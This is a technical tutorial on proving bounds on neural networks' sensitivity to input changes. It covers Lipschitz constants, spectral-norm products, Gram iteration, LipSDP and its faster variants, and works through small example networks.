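# Proving that a neural network's sensitivity is bounded: certificates based on linearisation

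## What a bound on sensitivity says

A sensitivity certificate for a neural network is a computed proof that a small change in the network's input can change its output by only a limited amount. The demand for certificates comes mainly from image classification, where small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can make a network change its answer. An attack algorithm that finds such a perturbation proves that one exists, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks yield an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound. A certificate provides that lower bound.

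Most certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for a function f on a given set if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the set,

where ‖·‖ is a measure of length, here the ordinary Euclidean one unless the text names another. If L works then so does every larger number. The smallest one that works is usually out of reach, and certifiers settle for something above it. The way to such a number leads through the network's derivatives.

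### The network and its Jacobian

A feed-forward network alternates affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) with an activation function σ, which acts on each coordinate separately. With three layers, the input x passes through

z₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), z₂ = σ(W₂z₁ + b₂), f(x) = W₃z₂ + b₃.

The matrices W are the weights and the vectors b are the biases. Two common activations are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve.

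The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at the point x. The chain rule gives it as a product, which Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, write out for any depth. For three layers it is

J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁.

Each D is a slope matrix, a diagonal matrix whose entries are the slopes of the activation at the values that reach that layer. Each slope is 0 or 1 for ReLU and between 0 and 1 for tanh. The weights are the same at every input, so J varies with x only through the slope matrices. The biases are not factors in the product, but they affect J because they help determine each neuron's slope at a given x.

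A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how the Jacobian changes with the input. Let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (2, 1) both neurons are active with slope 1, and the Jacobian is the row (0, 2). At (1, 2) the second neuron receives −1 and has slope 0, so the Jacobian is (1, 1). Where both neurons receive negative values, the Jacobian is zero and small input changes have no effect on the output.

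For a small input change δ, the linearised response J(x)δ approximates the output change using the derivatives at x. The true output change is J(x)δ plus a remainder, which a later section covers.

### Spectral norm and spectral radius

The spectral norm ‖A‖ of a matrix A is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, which is the maximum of ‖Av‖ over all vectors v of length 1. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, and is defined only for square matrices. The names are easily confused, but the two values can differ. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has spectral norm 10, because it sends (0, 1) to (10, 0) and sends no vector of length 1 to anything longer. Its spectral radius is 0, because both its eigenvalues are 0.

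The powers A, A², A³ and so on shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius ρ(A) is below 1, whatever happens in the first few steps. In the example, the second step already gives zero, since (10, 0) goes to (0, 0). But a feed-forward network applies its Jacobian to an input change only once. If that Jacobian is the matrix above, an input change of 0.1 can move the output by 1, which can't be determined from the eigenvalues. The spectral radius never exceeds the spectral norm, and the two are equal for symmetric matrices, but weight matrices and Jacobians are rarely symmetric. So the norm is the quantity to bound for one pass through a network, and the spectral radius becomes useful only for networks with feedback.

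### From slopes to distances

Everything that follows rests on the mean value inequality. Let f be differentiable on an open convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. If ‖J(z)‖ ≤ L at every point z of the region, then

‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖y − x‖ for all x and y in the region.

*Tight Lower Bounds under Matched High-Order Hölder Smoothness and Uniform Convexity* (2026) has a short version of the proof, in which the input moves along the segment from x to y. At time t, running from 0 to 1, the input is x + t(y − x). The output then moves with velocity J(x + t(y − x))(y − x), whose length is at most L · ‖y − x‖ by the assumption on J. After one unit of time, the output is therefore at most L · ‖y − x‖ from where it began.

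The proof uses convexity once, to keep the segment inside the region where the bound on J holds, and the result fails without it. Let g(t) = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2), which is 0 up to t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2 and stays there. On the union of the intervals 0 < t < 1 and 2 < t < 3, the slope of g is 0 at every point. Yet g is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, because it rises in the gap between them, which the slope bound doesn't cover.

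The converse also holds, so on a convex region the smallest Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this for functions with a single output. The converse holds because a derivative is a limit of ratios ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, none of which exceeds the Lipschitz constant. A bound obtained from the Jacobian can therefore be exact in principle. Any looseness comes from having to bound the Jacobian's norm at infinitely many points at once.

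### Networks with kinks

ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a ReLU network has no Jacobian at inputs where some neuron receives exactly 0. The usual substitute is Frank Clarke's generalised Jacobian. At a point x, it is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the limits of Jacobians along sequences that converge to x through points where the function is differentiable. A Lipschitz function always has such points near x, because Rademacher's theorem guarantees that it is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero. For ReLU, the generalised Jacobian contains only the slope 0 to the left of zero, only the slope 1 to the right, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 at zero.

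*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that the smallest Lipschitz constant over a region is the largest norm of any generalised Jacobian there, for functions with several outputs and any choice of norms. It states the theorem for all open sets, but the function g above shows that the set must also be convex. This doesn't affect the paper's algorithm, which works over bounded polytopes, which are convex.

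An upper bound that holds at all differentiable points also holds at the kinks. As *LipBaB* (2021) points out, a norm is a convex function, so it reaches its maximum over a convex hull at an extreme point, and the extreme points here are limits of ordinary Jacobians. For ReLU networks the problem is also finite. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses the fact that the Jacobian is the same at all inputs with the same activation pattern, the list of which neurons are on and which are off. A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, but with thousands of neurons this limit is far too large for checking them one by one to be practical.

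Automatic differentiation can return the wrong slope when the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1 everywhere. The deep-learning library PyTorch assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at zero, so it returns 2 for the slope of this function at x = 0. A certifier that instead lets both ReLU slopes range freely from 0 to 1 obtains every value from 0 to 2. That set is too large, but it contains the correct slope, so an upper bound computed from it is still valid. Jordan and Dimakis also show that for almost all choices of weights and biases, letting the slopes range freely gives the generalised Jacobian exactly.

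### Why one point proves nothing about its surroundings

The mean value inequality needs a bound on the Jacobian at every point of the region, so a small Jacobian at the input of interest is not enough to show that the network is insensitive there. For example, the one-neuron network h(t) = ReLU(100(t − 0.01)) has value 0 and slope 0 at t = 0, so its linearised response to any input change is 0. Yet its value at t = 0.05 is 4, because the derivative at t = 0 describes the function only up to t = 0.01, where the neuron switches on.

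Sampling the gradient at more points still gives only an estimate of a bound, not a proven one. Goodfellow showed this for CLEVER, a method that measures the gradient at randomly chosen points near an input and extrapolates statistically to the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit, which hardly changes the network's answers. The staircase is flat between jumps, so almost every sampled gradient is exactly zero, and CLEVER would rate a fragile network as highly robust. One could object that a staircase has no Lipschitz constant and so falls outside the method's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which give the function a very large Lipschitz constant. By narrowing the ramps, he could make the chance of sampling one as small as he liked.

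Sampling also falls short on networks that, unlike the staircase, nobody designed to defeat it. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact constants for small networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and compared the estimators with them. The largest gradient among random samples was on average 42 per cent below the true constant. CLEVER was 37 per cent below it on those networks but 28 per cent above it on networks trained on synthetic data, so one cannot correct its estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

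### From a Lipschitz constant to a robust prediction

A classifier gives one output per class and picks the class with the largest. Its prediction at x is robust at radius ε if every input within distance ε of x receives the same class. For each competing class, the margin m(x) is the top output minus the competing output. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, states the check in the form used here. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin itself. For any x′ within ε of x,

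m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L · ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ m(x) − L · ε.

If m(x) > L · ε, the right-hand side is positive and the competing class's score stays below the predicted class's score. With a margin of 1.2 and L = 3, the check certifies every radius below 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. At radius 0.35, the margin can fall by at most 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, so at least 0.15 remains.

The certifier repeats this for each competing class, and the class with the smallest margin need not be the one that limits the radius. A competitor with a margin of 1.2 and a constant of 3 allows a radius of 0.4, but one with a margin of 2 and a constant of 8 limits it to 0.25.

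Many methods compute L for the whole output vector. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) show in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the check then needs a factor of √2, because the top output can fall while the competing one rises. With the same figures of 1.2 and 3, the check now certifies only radii below about 0.28. Luo and colleagues generalise the factor to 2^(1 − 1/p) when both inputs and outputs are measured in the p-norm. In the maximum norm (p infinite), both outputs can move by the full L · ε, so the factor is 2 and the radius drops to 0.2.

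### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, so a certifier computes it once, and each further check takes a subtraction and a comparison. However, *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that the constant has to cover pairs of inputs far from each other and far from any realistic data. Some networks have no global constant. Luo and colleagues report that standard dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has none.

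A local constant holds on a stated region, typically a small ball around one input. It is never larger than the best global constant, but it must be computed separately for each region and certifies nothing outside that region. The function h has the local constant 0 on the interval from −0.01 to 0.01. With L = 0, the check m(x) > L · ε passes for every ε, but the conclusion is valid only for ε up to 0.01. In general, a constant valid on a ball of radius r certifies only radii that are below m(x)/L and no larger than r.

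How much tighter a local constant is than a global one depends on the network. On a network without special training for robustness, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a constant 39.9 times their estimate of the true global constant, which was only 1.13 times their estimate of the local one. Most of the looseness on that network therefore came from how the bound was computed, and little came from using a global constant. The factor of 39.9 may be too high, because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, which can underestimate them.

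### Sound and complete methods

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. For the margin check, this means that L must never be an underestimate. Overestimating L keeps the check sound but makes it certify fewer inputs. In the extreme case, which Murray calls vacuous, the certifier is sound because it certifies no inputs.

Kuang and colleagues give a two-neuron example of how large an overestimate can be. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Multiplying the two layers' constants gives a bound of 1,000,000. A certifier using this bound would be sound, but for a margin of 1.2 it would certify a radius of only about one millionth.

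A complete method certifies every robust input. The margin check is not complete even with the exact Lipschitz constant, because that constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the region and the margin may not fall that steeply the whole way. For example, a classifier with margin 4.5 − h(t) has a smallest Lipschitz constant of 100. At t = 0 and radius 0.05, the check does not certify the prediction, because the margin of 4.5 is less than 100 × 0.05 = 5. But the prediction is robust, since the true margin never falls below 0.5 within that radius.

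Complete verifiers have to reason about the network's activation patterns in detail and take exponential time in the worst case. The exact Lipschitz constant is hardly easier to compute. Jordan and Dimakis show, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that for ReLU networks whose input is measured in the 1-norm or the maximum norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the constant to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the problem. On networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish 1s from 7s, their exact algorithm took 69 seconds on average, while a relaxed version took a quarter of a second and overestimated the constant by 39 per cent. A certifier that uses the overestimate is still sound, and most practical methods accept a looser bound in this way to reduce computing time.

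### Three questions for any certificate

A statement such as "L = 3" is incomplete without the set over which the bound holds, which may be all inputs or only a region. If it is a region, the reader also needs to know whether it is convex and large enough to contain the perturbations of interest.

The meaning of a bound on sensitivity depends on the norm used to measure changes in the input. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.4 allows a single pixel to change by 0.4 if the others stay fixed. If all 784 pixels change by the same amount, each can change by only 0.4 / 28, or about 0.014, which is less than four of the 255 steps in an 8-bit greyscale image. A certificate in one norm can be converted into a certificate in another, but the result is often much weaker.

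The inequalities above assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round, both when they run the network and when they compute L. Murray shows that rounding while running the network can by itself make a certificate false.

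## Bounds computed from the weights alone

The slope matrices D₁(x) and D₂(x) are the only parts of the Jacobian J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁ that depend on the input, and for ReLU and tanh their entries lie between 0 and 1. A bound on the Jacobian's norm that holds for all slope matrices with entries in that range is therefore a global Lipschitz constant, and it can be computed from the weights alone. Multiplying the layers' norms gives the bound that needs the least computation. Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds but needs more computation.

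### Multiplying the layers' norms

The spectral norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the spectral norms, so

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₃‖ · ‖D₂(x)‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖D₁(x)‖ · ‖W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₃‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

The second step holds because multiplying a vector by a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen it. Other activations may contribute their own factor. PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number a, contributes max(1, |a|), as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes.

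A bound on a margin can be slightly tighter than one that multiplies the norms of all the layers. The difference between outputs j and i depends on the last weight matrix only through row j minus row i. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) therefore multiplies the norms of the earlier layers by the length of that vector. This gives a separate constant for each pair of classes and avoids the factor of √2 needed with a constant for the whole output vector.

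### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A certifier has to approximate the spectral norm of a large matrix M iteratively, and it matters whether the estimate is too high or too low. The standard method, power iteration, starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and returns ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖. Each multiplication turns v further towards the direction that M stretches most. But the returned value is the stretch of a single vector, and the norm is the maximum over all vectors, so power iteration approaches the norm from below.

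The matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has norm 1.6180. Starting from (1, 0), one step of power iteration gives v = (1, 1). Then Mv = (2, 1), and the estimate is √5 / √2, or 1.581. A certifier that used 1.581 as its Lipschitz constant would accept a margin of 1.6 at radius 1, which is below the 1.618 that the true norm requires. A second step raises the estimate to 1.617, which is still too low. Tobler and colleagues point out that the method may not converge if the starting vector is orthogonal to the direction of greatest stretch. For the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, starting from (0, 1) gives an estimate of 0.1 at every step, a hundredth of the true norm.

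Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which works on the matrix itself. Set M₀ = M and Mₙ₊₁ = MₙᵀMₙ. The upper bound after n steps is

‖M‖ ≤ ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The proof needs two facts. First, ‖MᵀM‖ = ‖M‖², so each step squares the spectral norm and ‖Mₙ‖ equals ‖M‖ to the power 2ⁿ. Second, the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm, because its square is the sum of all the eigenvalues of MᵀM and the square of the spectral norm is only the largest of them. Taking the 2ⁿ-th root then gives the bound.

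For the same M, the Frobenius norm is √3, so the bound before any iteration is 1.732. The first Gram iterate has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) and Frobenius norm √7, and the square root of that norm gives a bound of 1.627. The second has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5) and Frobenius norm √47, and the fourth root of that norm gives a bound of 1.6181. All three bounds are above the spectral norm of M, which is 1.6180 to four decimal places.

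The excess shrinks quickly for large matrices too. If MᵀM has r nonzero eigenvalues, the Frobenius norm is at most √r times the spectral norm, and taking the root after n steps reduces that factor to r^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹). For a 128 × 128 matrix and 11 steps, the factor is at most 1.0012, so the product of the bounds over eight such layers is less than 1 per cent too high.

The entries of Mₙ grow very fast, so Tobler and colleagues divide by the Frobenius norm at each step. They compute with exact fractions, which would become unmanageably long, so they truncate each entry to 16 decimal places. They then add an upper bound on the norm of the discarded part, which keeps the result above the true norm. A later section covers Murray's more recent version, which runs the iteration in float64 arithmetic and tracks the rounding errors.

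### How loose the product can be

A network with weight matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) and a ReLU between them has a product bound of 100, because each matrix has norm 10. But the layers multiply the first coordinate by 10 and then 0.1, and the second by 0.1 and then 10. Since ReLU(10x) = 10 · ReLU(x), these factors cancel, so the network computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and its true constant is 1. The product would be right only if the direction the first layer stretches most came out as the direction the second layer stretches most.

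The error can compound with depth. Kuang and colleagues call the product the trivial bound and cite earlier results in which it was too large by factors from about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

They also show that rescaling the neurons removes part of the looseness. Let Λ be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Diagonal matrices commute, so Λ⁻¹DΛ = D for every slope matrix D, and for a network with one hidden layer

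‖W₂ D W₁‖ = ‖W₂Λ · D · Λ⁻¹W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂Λ‖ · ‖Λ⁻¹W₁‖.

Every positive Λ gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search for one that makes the bound tighter. If the search stops early, the bound is still valid but may be looser. In the example, Λ = diag(10, 0.1) turns both matrices into the identity and the bound into 1. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the search took 31 seconds and lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94.

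Rescaling cannot remove looseness that comes from ignoring the signs of the slopes. An example is f(x) = σ(3x) − σ(x), where the activation σ has slopes between 0 and 1. The slope of f is 3a − b, with a and b both between 0 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 3. The product argument uses only the fact that the slopes of σ are at most 1 in absolute value. If σ could also have slopes of −1, f could have slope 4, so the product bound cannot be below 4 even after rescaling. Without rescaling, it is √10 · √2, or about 4.47. Semidefinite programs can give tighter bounds because they also use the lower limit of 0.

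### Training networks with a small product

The product of norms depends on how the weights express a function as well as on the function itself. The matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) compute the same network as two identity matrices, but their product of norms is 100 times as large. Training can therefore reduce the product considerably while hardly changing the network's answers. Kuang and colleagues prove that when a stack of linear layers computes the identity, the smallest possible product is 1, the true constant, and the stack reaches it exactly when each layer stretches all directions equally. They have no such theorem for networks with activations, where they offer this result as motivation.

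The simplest way to use this freedom is to penalise the product in the training loss. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* does this in the style of GloRo, a method that Klas Leino and colleagues published in 2021, and estimates the norms by power iteration during training. An underestimate does no harm at this stage because no proof depends on it, and the certifier can compute upper bounds on the norms after training.

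Other designs cap the norms directly instead of penalising them. Almost-Orthogonal Layers, one of the methods that Kuang and colleagues compare, divide the columns of each weight matrix W by amounts computed from the row sums of |WᵀW|. Gershgorin's eigenvalue theorem guarantees that the rescaled matrix has norm at most 1 for any W. The product of the layers' norms therefore stays at most 1 throughout training, and scaling the input and output by a fixed factor sets the bound on the Lipschitz constant to any desired value.

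In *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) restrict the weights to circulant matrices, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The Fourier transform diagonalises such a matrix, so its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among its Fourier coefficients and can be computed without iteration. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has coefficients 4 and 2, so its norm is 4. As the final classifier on top of fixed image features, circulant layers gave smaller Lipschitz bounds than dense layers and used about a third as many parameters. These bounds cover changes in the features, not in the image, and Margaryan and Hamelryck present their certificates as geometric diagnostics, not robustness guarantees.

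Verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a certifier also certifies, shows how well norm-controlled training works. Tobler and colleagues measured it for GloRo-trained ReLU networks without biases. On MNIST, with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and a radius of 0.3, it was about 95.4 per cent. Their certifier accepted 95.74 per cent of the test images, and attacks found harmful perturbations for about 2.5 per cent. At most 1.72 per cent of the images were robust but uncertified, so the looseness of the product bound had very little effect on this network.

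The results are weaker on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, a network with 1,664 hidden neurons classified 89.1 per cent correctly and reached a verified robust accuracy of 79.54 per cent at radius 0.25. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were 57.7 and 35.95 per cent at radius 0.141. At that radius, if all 3,072 colour values change equally, each can change by only about 0.0025, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. Leino's unverified certifier accepted almost the same inputs on these networks, so the low CIFAR-10 score comes from the network and its training rather than the extra care in computing norms. Tobler and colleagues report that the best unverified result on CIFAR-10 at this radius is 78.1 per cent, achieved with more advanced architectures. They suggest that dense ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate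 and robust on this task.

Checking one output took about 8 milliseconds regardless of the network's size. Computing the norms in exact arithmetic took 20 minutes for the Fashion-MNIST network and hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray writes that the most recent work applies Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters, though size alone does not show how useful those certificates are.

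### LipSDP: using the sign of the slopes

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced a tighter bound, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It is computed by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no positive eigenvalues. Solvers find the global optimum of such problems in polynomial time.

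The method compares two passes through the network, on inputs x and y. Suppose a neuron receives u in one pass and v in the other. Write Δu = u − v and Δz = σ(u) − σ(v). The slope of the line between the two points on the activation's graph is s = Δz / Δu, and it lies between 0 and 1. Therefore s(1 − s) ≥ 0, and multiplying by (Δu)² gives

Δz · (Δu − Δz) ≥ 0.

This inequality means that when a neuron's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by at most the same amount. It holds for every pair of values, however far apart, so the method needs no derivatives and treats kinks like any other point.

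Now take one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. With Δx = x − y, the changes at the hidden neurons' inputs are the entries of W₁Δx, and the output changes by W₂Δz. The biases cancel in the subtraction. Give each neuron i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix T. Multiplying each neuron's inequality by 2λᵢ and adding them up gives

2 Δzᵀ T (W₁Δx − Δz) ≥ 0.

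The goal is to prove ‖W₂Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for some number ρ, which makes √ρ a Lipschitz constant. It is enough to show that

‖W₂Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Δzᵀ T (W₁Δx − Δz) ≤ 0 for all vectors Δx and Δz,

because the last term on the left is never negative for changes that the network can produce. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in Δx and Δz, so the condition is that its matrix has no positive eigenvalues:

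[ −ρI , W₁ᵀT ; TW₁ , W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and I is the identity matrix. The matrix is linear in ρ and T, so a solver can search for the T that allows the smallest ρ.

With one input, one hidden neuron and one output, f(x) = vσ(wx + b), the multiplier is a single number t. The condition becomes 2t ≥ v² together with

ρ(2t − v²) ≥ w²t².

The smallest ρ for a given t is w²t² / (2t − v²), and setting its derivative to zero gives t = v². Then ρ = w²v⁴ / v² = w²v², and the Lipschitz bound is |wv|. The bound is exact for ReLU with nonzero weights, since the slope of f is wv wherever the neuron is active. The product of norms gives the same value.

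The two methods differ once there are two neurons. Let f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5. Because tanh is odd, f can be written with input weights (−1, −1) and output weights (−1, 1). Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. With T equal to the identity, the quadratic form is −(ρa² + 2a(b + c) + (b + c)²), where a is the change in the input and b and c are the changes at the two neurons. This is at most zero for all a, b and c exactly when ρ ≥ 1, so LipSDP proves a Lipschitz constant of 1. The steepest slope of f is about 0.93.

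### The error about coupled multipliers

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier for each layer, and LipSDP-Neuron has one for each neuron, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for each pair of neurons, which makes T non-diagonal. They presented it as the most accurate variant, arguing that the slope inequality should also hold between neurons because all neurons apply the same activation function.

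Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* with the two-neuron tanh network above. The matrix T with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) couples its two neurons. Both neurons have the same input weight, so TW₁ is zero. The lower right block W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T equals −T, which has no positive eigenvalues. The matrix condition therefore holds for every ρ ≥ 0, so LipSDP-Network falsely certifies an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant for a function with slope 0.93.

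The error lies in the lemma behind the coupling. For two neurons, the coupled inequality requires

(Δz₁ − Δz₂) · ((Δu₁ − Δu₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose the first ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0, and the second rises by 1. Then Δu₁ − Δu₂ is 0.5 and Δz₁ − Δz₂ is −1, so the left-hand side is −1.5. The neuron with the larger input change has the smaller output change because the two neurons start at different points on the activation's graph. The slope inequality holds for two values on one graph, but not for changes that start at different points.

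Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem with diagonal T, for which the proof is valid, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are unaffected. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still presents LipSDP with the set of multipliers from the disproved lemma, so implementers working from a secondary account may want to check that T is diagonal.

### How tight LipSDP is

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their bounds nearly matched the true Lipschitz constant on MNIST networks with five hidden layers. They judged this by the norm of the product of the weight matrices (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ for three layers), which they took as a lower bound on the constant. However, this norm can exceed the constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.

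If the biases of a ReLU network are large enough, all its neurons are active for inputs near zero, and the Jacobian there is W₃W₂W₁. A method that ignores the biases must give a bound that holds in this case, so its bound cannot be less than ‖W₃W₂W₁‖. A bound close to that norm is therefore nearly the best possible from the weights alone, though the network with its actual biases may be much less sensitive.

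Kuang and colleagues show how large the remaining gap can be. Their example has d ReLU neurons, with d even, that each receive x plus a bias and whose outputs are added with alternating signs. If all the biases are equal, the outputs cancel and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half of the neurons switch on before the others and the slope reaches d/2 in absolute value. Both networks have the same weights, so every sound bound computed from the weights alone is at least d/2 for both. The product of norms gives d, and LipSDP gives exactly d/2. Only a method that works out which neurons can be active, such as the regional bounds in the next section, can give a bound below d/2.

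### Cost and faster variants

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so the program becomes slow to solve as the network grows. On networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds on the larger network. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers, bounded each block and multiplied the bounds. This took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer, but each split brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

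Later work tried to keep the accuracy with less computation. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) restricted T to entries near the diagonal, so that most blocks of the large matrix are zero and a solver can split the problem into smaller ones. Pauli's counterexample couples two neighbouring neurons, so it also rules out such a banded T if the off-diagonal entries come from the original coupling terms. With a diagonal T, the matrix is sparse anyway because each layer interacts only with the next.

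The loop transformation takes less computation than LipSDP. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as an intermediate between the norm product and LipSDP. It splits the activation into a linear part and a residual, so an activation with input u and slopes between 0 and 1 becomes u/2 plus a residual with slopes between −1/2 and 1/2. For one hidden layer this gives the bound ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖, which is never larger than the norm product and requires computing only one more norm.

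ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, replaces the one large program with a small one per layer. Where the norm product passes a single number from layer to layer, ECLipsE passes a matrix that records how large the difference between the two passes can be in each direction. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write out the recursion for its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, which needs no solver at all. Starting from M₁ = I, each hidden layer k computes

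Λₖ = I / ‖WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖ and Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ.

The Lipschitz bound is √‖WM⁻¹Wᵀ‖, where W is the last weight matrix and M is the last matrix M in the sequence. The number of norm computations grows only linearly with the number of layers.

Any nonnegative multipliers that satisfy LipSDP's matrix condition give a valid bound, and the solver is needed only to find the best ones. Syed and Hu explain that the norm product and ECLipsE-Fast each correspond to a particular choice of multipliers, so LipSDP with optimal multipliers is never worse than either. ECLipsE-Fast's multipliers don't depend on the later layers, so they are generally not optimal. Syed and Hu also derive other closed-form choices. ECLipsE-SN multiplies Λₖ by a constant between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-GC computes a separate multiplier for each neuron from the row sums of |WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ|, so it needs no spectral norm in the recursion.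 All of these bounds are valid and none is best on every network, so a certifier can compute several and keep the smallest.

The following table shows the results of applying the methods to the two small networks from this section: the ReLU network with weights diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), and Pauli's tanh network.

| Method | Diagonal ReLU network | Two-neuron tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 100 | 2 |
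| Product after the best rescaling | 1 | 2 |
| Loop transformation | 50.5 | 1 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.7 | 1.41 |
| ECLipsE-GC, constant 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 50.0 | 1 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 1 |
| True constant | 1 | 0.93 |

On the diagonal network, the methods with a separate multiplier or scale for each neuron compute the exact answer, unlike those with one multiplier per layer. Rescaling doesn't tighten the bound on the tanh network, because the looseness comes from the signs of the slopes.

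On the MNIST network whose rescaled product was 21.94, Kuang and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.88 with ECLipsE in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. The plain product was 26.78, so rescaling achieved a little more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. They report that the two methods give nearly equal bounds in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser. Lowering the constant from 26.78 to 17.88 increases the certified radius for a given margin by half. All these comparisons assume that the solver's answer satisfies the matrix condition exactly, an assumption discussed in a later section on rounding.

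### Training for a constant that is easy to verify

LipSDP can also be used during training. Pauli and colleagues keep two copies of the weights, one that fits the data and one that satisfies LipSDP's matrix condition for a chosen Lipschitz constant, and their algorithm brings the two closer together. The guarantee holds for the second copy at every step, but each step requires solving a semidefinite program, and T stays fixed because the condition is not jointly linear in the weights and T. A 2023 design called Sandwich writes its layers in a form that satisfies the LipSDP condition for all parameter values, so it can be trained by ordinary gradient descent without a semidefinite solver.

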